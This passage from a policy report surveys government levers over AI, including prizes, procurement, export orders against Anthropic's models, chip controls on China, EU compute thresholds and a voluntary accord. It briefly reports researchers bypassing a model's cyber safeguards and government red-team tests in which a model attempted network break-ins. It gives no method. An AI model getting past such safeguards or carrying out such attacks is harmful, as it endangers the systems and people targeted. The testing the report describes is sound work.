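DARPA later used a prize to favour defenders in computer security. Its AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems so that anyone could use them.

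Prizes work less well when the sponsor cannot define success clearly. A judge can see whether a car has crossed a desert or whether a program still has a flaw. Judging whether AI is trustworthy or good for workers would be much harder, and teams would probably learn to do well on whatever test the judges chose.

### Purchase commitments

In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if somebody can make it well enough. This favours companies with a new technology and no customers. Computer chips are the closest precedent. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price of a circuit had fallen from about $50 to just over $2, and private customers were buying most of the circuits.

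Governments have hardly tried to use purchasing to steer AI development. In November 2025 Britain said it would spend up to £100 million as a first customer for AI chips from British start-ups, provided the chips met a set standard. This could help a new design that customers avoid because nobody else has bought it. But Nvidia's data-centre business was taking in that much in less than six hours, so the commitment can only help a start-up if private customers soon follow.

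The 1960s programme had much more power over the market because the government was virtually the only buyer. A government that wants the same influence over AI has to find a product that few others buy yet, such as a translation model for a minor language or an extremely secure model for running a power grid.

### Conditions on what governments buy

Governments also buy a lot of ordinary AI, and they can attach conditions. A ministry that insists on running models on its own machines favours open-weight developers, while one that insists on inspecting the training data favours projects such as Apertus and Olmo. Unlike a grant, a condition can cost the government little if several suppliers already meet it.

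However, the money involved may be too small to influence a leading company. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US government agencies for $1, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents per agency. Companies that charge so little are hoping for later sales, influence or a good reputation. A government can use those hopes as leverage, but it has little revenue to withhold.

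The United States has tried to use procurement to change how models behave. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral. Within four months OpenAI and Anthropic had both published measurements of political bias in their models. The order may have encouraged them, but Anthropic had been training its models to treat political views even-handedly since early 2024, so it may have published its measurements anyway.

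The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows more clearly what a buyer can achieve. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and got the work, while Anthropic kept its limits and lost it. The Pentagon chose which company's rules applied inside the US military, but it did not get Anthropic to drop its limits or any company to build a different kind of model. Buyers in several countries could demand more if they agreed on the same conditions, because a company would then have to meet one demanding standard to sell to all of them.

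### Speeding up protection

Many people who worry about AI want public money to pay for differential technology development, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes several ways to do this. A funder can pay to make the risky technology safer, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also pay for defences against the technology, such as software that repairs security flaws, or support a less risky substitute, as LawZero hopes its Scientist AI will be.

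The main difficulty is that the same technique can often serve both helpful and harmful purposes. A system that helps engineers find and repair flaws will also help criminals find flaws to exploit. Making a model better at following instructions makes it safer when people use it carefully, but also more profitable and more useful to someone with bad intentions.

A funder therefore has to compare how much the work speeds up each side. Suppose attackers will have a powerful new tool in 30 months and defenders will have an answer to it in 36, which leaves six months of danger. A grant brings the defence forward by 12 months, but because the techniques overlap, it also brings the attack forward by ten. The attack now arrives in month 20 and the defence in month 24, so the dangerous period shrinks from six months to four. But everyone also has ten months less to prepare for it, and whether the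 grant is an improvement depends on what they would have done with that time.

In practice nobody can know these dates, and researchers who want the grant are likely to be optimistic about them. Funders can still look for work that helps defenders much more than attackers. Rewriting old software to rule out whole classes of flaws does little for attackers. Paying hospitals and water companies to install software fixes sooner helps attackers even less, and it makes every defensive tool more useful.

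Who gets a tool first also matters. A company that checks its software before release can fix a flaw before any attacker sees it. Software already in use is more exposed, particularly if nobody maintains it. A funder could give maintainers of important software a few months with a new flaw-finding system before publishing it. This only works if nobody leaks the system and attackers do not already have something as good.

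## How do laws and trade controls decide which paths stay open?

A government that cannot outspend AI companies can still restrict what they do. Bans and licences cost the public little and can work much faster than subsidies. In June 2026 the US government used an export control to take Anthropic's best models offline within hours.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

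Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

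The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the Amazon report. If those tests are right, the order took very little away from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but other researchers could easily repeat them on publicly available models.

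On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions that Anthropic agreed to: look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

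Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside compute for government research. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests, which makes the model slightly less useful to programmers everywhere.

### How much power the order gave the government

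The export order changed the rules Anthropic works under but not its technology or leadership. Even so, the company gave way much faster than in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could only take away military business, while the order stopped Anthropic from selling its newest models to anyone. The order's conditions were also easier to accept, since Anthropic had already been letting the government test its models for nearly two years.

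The effect reached other companies too. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no such order, but the government had asked it to limit the release.

The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code, and that US regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. The government could reply that access to Fable lets users distill it, but the same regulations do not treat giving a finished program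 to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. One company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

Rozenshtein finds the legal argument more plausible, at least for model weights. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access. He and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) call for Congress to set proper rules. Until it does, a company has to plan for the possibility that officials will suspend its main product with little warning.

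The government has its own reasons to use this power sparingly. A long ban would reduce the income that pays for American AI and send customers elsewhere, which probably helps explain why this one lasted less than three weeks.

### How other governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not blame either side, but said that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said the order also became a leading topic in the AI talks at the G7 summit that week.

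Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance turned many Europeans against American technology companies. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), he expects the embargo to cause a similar loss of trust. The Snowden affair led to years of reforms and negotiations, but Europe's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. That precedent suggests the damage would take time to repair even if the administration lifted the embargo quickly.

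Kerry counts about 135 sovereign AI projects with government funding in 46 countries. That shows how many governments already wanted independence, but it doesn't show how many changed course because of the order. The European Future AI Initiative, for instance, seems to continue a plan that predates the order. Better evidence of the order's effect would be governments moving work from American models to others, which nobody seems to have measured yet.

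Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) think in *Sovereign by necessity?* that countries should negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve. They consider training frontier models out of reach for almost every country except the United States and China, which hold about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such systems. Guarantees would be the cheapest protection, but a government might break them if it thought its security was at stake.

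### Did chip controls slow China down?

The US government has restricted AI chips for much longer than AI models. In October 2022 it limited sales to China of the most powerful chips and the machines for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the limits. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its reasoning model.

The controls have left China short of hardware. About 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to IFP, an American think tank. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, finds that even under generous assumptions about production, Huawei's AI chips would supply only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

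According to Epoch AI, this is hard to change because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Nvidia has about 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects that gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia also gets more computing power from each unit of memory, and Epoch expects this advantage to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei's total computing power at about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. These figures are lower than the Council's, but on either estimate Huawei is far from replacing Nvidia.

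Chinese developers have felt the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Yet the best Chinese models have remained only months behind American ones. One reason may be that discovering new methods often takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues important innovations and estimates how many of them researchers could still have found under various limits on compute. It concludes that chip controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress much in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for it. Distillation, smuggling and rented chips have also helped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls themselves provide no way to check who is using a chip after its sale or to detect shipments through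 third countries.

### Did they push China towards other methods?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied public projects related to language models in order to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the US. The rise was sharpest when the announcement restricted advanced chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards ways of running and adapting models with less compute.

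These results fit the idea that scarcity encouraged efficiency and openness, but they are correlations. ChatGPT appeared seven weeks after the October 2022 controls and would have increased interest in language models anyway. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones removes some of that effect, but it doesn't remove any difference in how strongly the two countries reacted. China's government was promoting open-source software before the controls, and a company trying to catch up has a commercial reason to give its models away.

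The evidence on chips has a similar problem. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Those increases suggest more effort but don't show that the companies made better chips. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since well before the 2022 controls, so the controls may not explain all of the increase.

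The US government relaxed its rules and approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. By April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from these sales, according to AI Central. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. The Chinese government now seems willing to accept worse chips in exchange for independence.

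The trade controls probably limited how much computing Chinese developers could do and also strengthened the case for efficient methods and domestic chips. It is hard to say how much either effect mattered, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

In the long run, the export controls may put Chinese AI on a more separate path. Each Chinese engineer who writes software for domestic chips makes them more useful to the next. Such increasing returns have long favoured Nvidia. However, Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon each use different software. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* warns that developers may have to support all of them, so no Chinese chip maker would get the full benefit.

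### China's own draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

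The draft does almost the reverse of the June order, which cut off people who only used a model remotely. A Chinese company could keep selling remote access to a restricted model from its own data centres, but a foreign bank that wanted to run the model on its own machines might need the Chinese government's approval. The draft therefore favours services that depend on a Chinese company over copies that a foreign customer controls.

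China's new export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. A university can keep using a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but it might get the next one late or not at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The final list will matter more than that assurance, especially to developers such as AI Singapore that build on Alibaba's models.

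### Rules based on compute

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that a model above this threshold is harmless. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group or change the threshold.

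A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of text

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and its developers first trained it on about 15 trillion pieces of text, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63 per cent of the threshold. Olmo 3 used about an eighth of the threshold, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly four times the threshold. The rule therefore exempted the leading university and nonprofit models, at least at first. Apertus may lose its exemption because later training also counts, and about 60 per cent more computation would put it over the threshold.

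Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data, and can skip some of the paperwork if they release a model openly. Somebody who adapts an existing model usually counts as a new developer only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute, so a hospital that adjusts Apertus for its own records is unlikely to take on a developer's duties. The Act doesn't cover AI made only for scientific research or AI used only for military purposes.

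A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. At the rate Kembery reports, developers could match a model that needs 10^25 operations today with about 1.6 × 10^23 four years later. The Act's strictest duties would not apply to the later model unless the Commission intervened. Cheaper chips would also let more universities exceed the threshold with models far behind the frontier.

### Do such rules protect large companies?

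Critics often argue that regulation helps big companies because they can afford lawyers. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, provides good evidence for this. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new apps fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites soon used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for these suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated.

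But the privacy law applied to almost everyone who handled personal data, including very small firms, whereas a compute threshold exempts most small developers. At the speed of the Swiss supercomputer, 10^25 operations would take about 9.5 million GPU hours, or $24 million at $2.50 an hour. If complying with the extra duties cost $2 million, it would add about 8 per cent to the compute bill of a developer just over the threshold, but only 0.2 per cent to that of a company spending $1 billion.

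The $2 million figure is invented, but any fixed cost would have the same effect. The threshold matters little to a university well below it or to a very large developer, but it gives a medium-sized developer, such as a future Apertus team, some reason to stay just below it. A rule could avoid this by also depending on revenue. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that use more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

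Not all large companies welcome the EU's rules, either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. The claim that rules entrench big firms is therefore well supported for broad rules but much weaker for well-designed thresholds.

### Competition law

Competition authorities could keep paths open by stopping cloud companies from controlling the developers they invest in. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had varying rights to share the developers' revenue, influence their decisions or limit whom they worked with. The deals also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

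Authorities have done little to break up these partnerships. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at all three, and at Microsoft's smaller deal with Mistral, and decided it could not investigate any of them as a merger. The US Justice Department asked a court in 2024 to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, then dropped the request. A forced sale might have made Anthropic more independent, but could also have made it harder for smaller developers to find investors.

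Authorities have had more success in protecting competitors' access to customers. A US court barred Google in 2025 from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. In December that year, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. From January 2027, EU law will ban cloud providers from charging customers to move their data elsewhere. This should make it easier for a ministry to change suppliers.

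These measures mostly help companies compete with each other on the same path. For example, a court can stop Google from shutting out a rival chatbot, but it cannot make anyone fund a different path, such as world models.

### Rules on open weights

Governments have mostly chosen not to restrict open-weight models. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule within months. The EU and China offer or plan easier treatment for open releases.

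That leniency may become harder to defend. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it fully broke into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so those models would have been less capable of attack in ordinary customers' hands.

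A ban on publishing the weights of such models would protect people only if most countries that make them joined. If the US government acted alone, it would stop American developers but leave Chinese weights available. It could also forbid Americans from using them, but criminals would probably ignore that ban. Governments that count on open weights as a reserve would lose more, because future versions might never come out.

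### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards are final.

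The accord covers six rich companies that can easily afford an auditor, and it places no duties on universities or small developers. It could make safe coexistence more likely if the auditors see unreleased models and can publish what they find. But it does not bind Chinese developers, and Microsoft is not among the six.

The commitments are voluntary, but companies learned in June that the government can hurt them in other ways, which may make them keep their promises. Officials could also treat two companies differently for breaking the same promise, because no law defines what the companies promised or what should happen if they fail.

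### The levers compared

The table also includes grants, public compute and purchasing. The evidence ratings are rough judgements, and evidence that a lever worked in energy or chips counts for less than evidence from AI.

| Lever | Path favoured | Path disfavoured | Speed of effect | How easily reversed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cutting off a model | Open-weight and sovereign AI abroad | The targeted company | Hours | Easily, though trust may not return | Strong that it works, weak that customers switch |
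| Chip export controls | American developers, and Chinese chip makers | Chinese developers who need the most compute | Months to years | With difficulty, once buyers have adapted | Strong on hardware, moderate on changes in methods |
| China's draft controls | Chinese online services | Foreigners running restricted Chinese models themselves | Months | Easily | None yet |
| Compute thresholds | Universities and others below the line | Developers just above it | One to three years | Fairly easily, by changing the number | Weak, mostly from privacy law |
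| Competition law | Smaller companies on the main path | Cloud companies with exclusive deals | Weeks for urgent orders, years for most cases | With difficulty after a final ruling | Weak |
| Lenient rules on open weights | Universities, small firms and states without frontier models | Companies that sell closed models | Immediate | Only for future models | Moderate |
| White House accord | Companies willing to accept audits | None directly | Months | Very easily | None yet |
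| Small early grants | Universities and start-ups with untested ideas | None directly | Years to decades | Easily, but the knowledge remains | Strong in energy, a few cases in AI |
| Repeated public compute | University and national models | None directly | One to two years | Easily, by ending the allocation | Moderate, from BLOOM and Apertus |
| Purchase commitments | New technologies without customers | Established suppliers | Years | With difficulty during the contract | Strong for early chips and solar power, none for AI models |
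| Conditions on government purchases | Suppliers that accept them | Suppliers that refuse | Months | Easily | Moderate for choosing suppliers, weak for changing technology |
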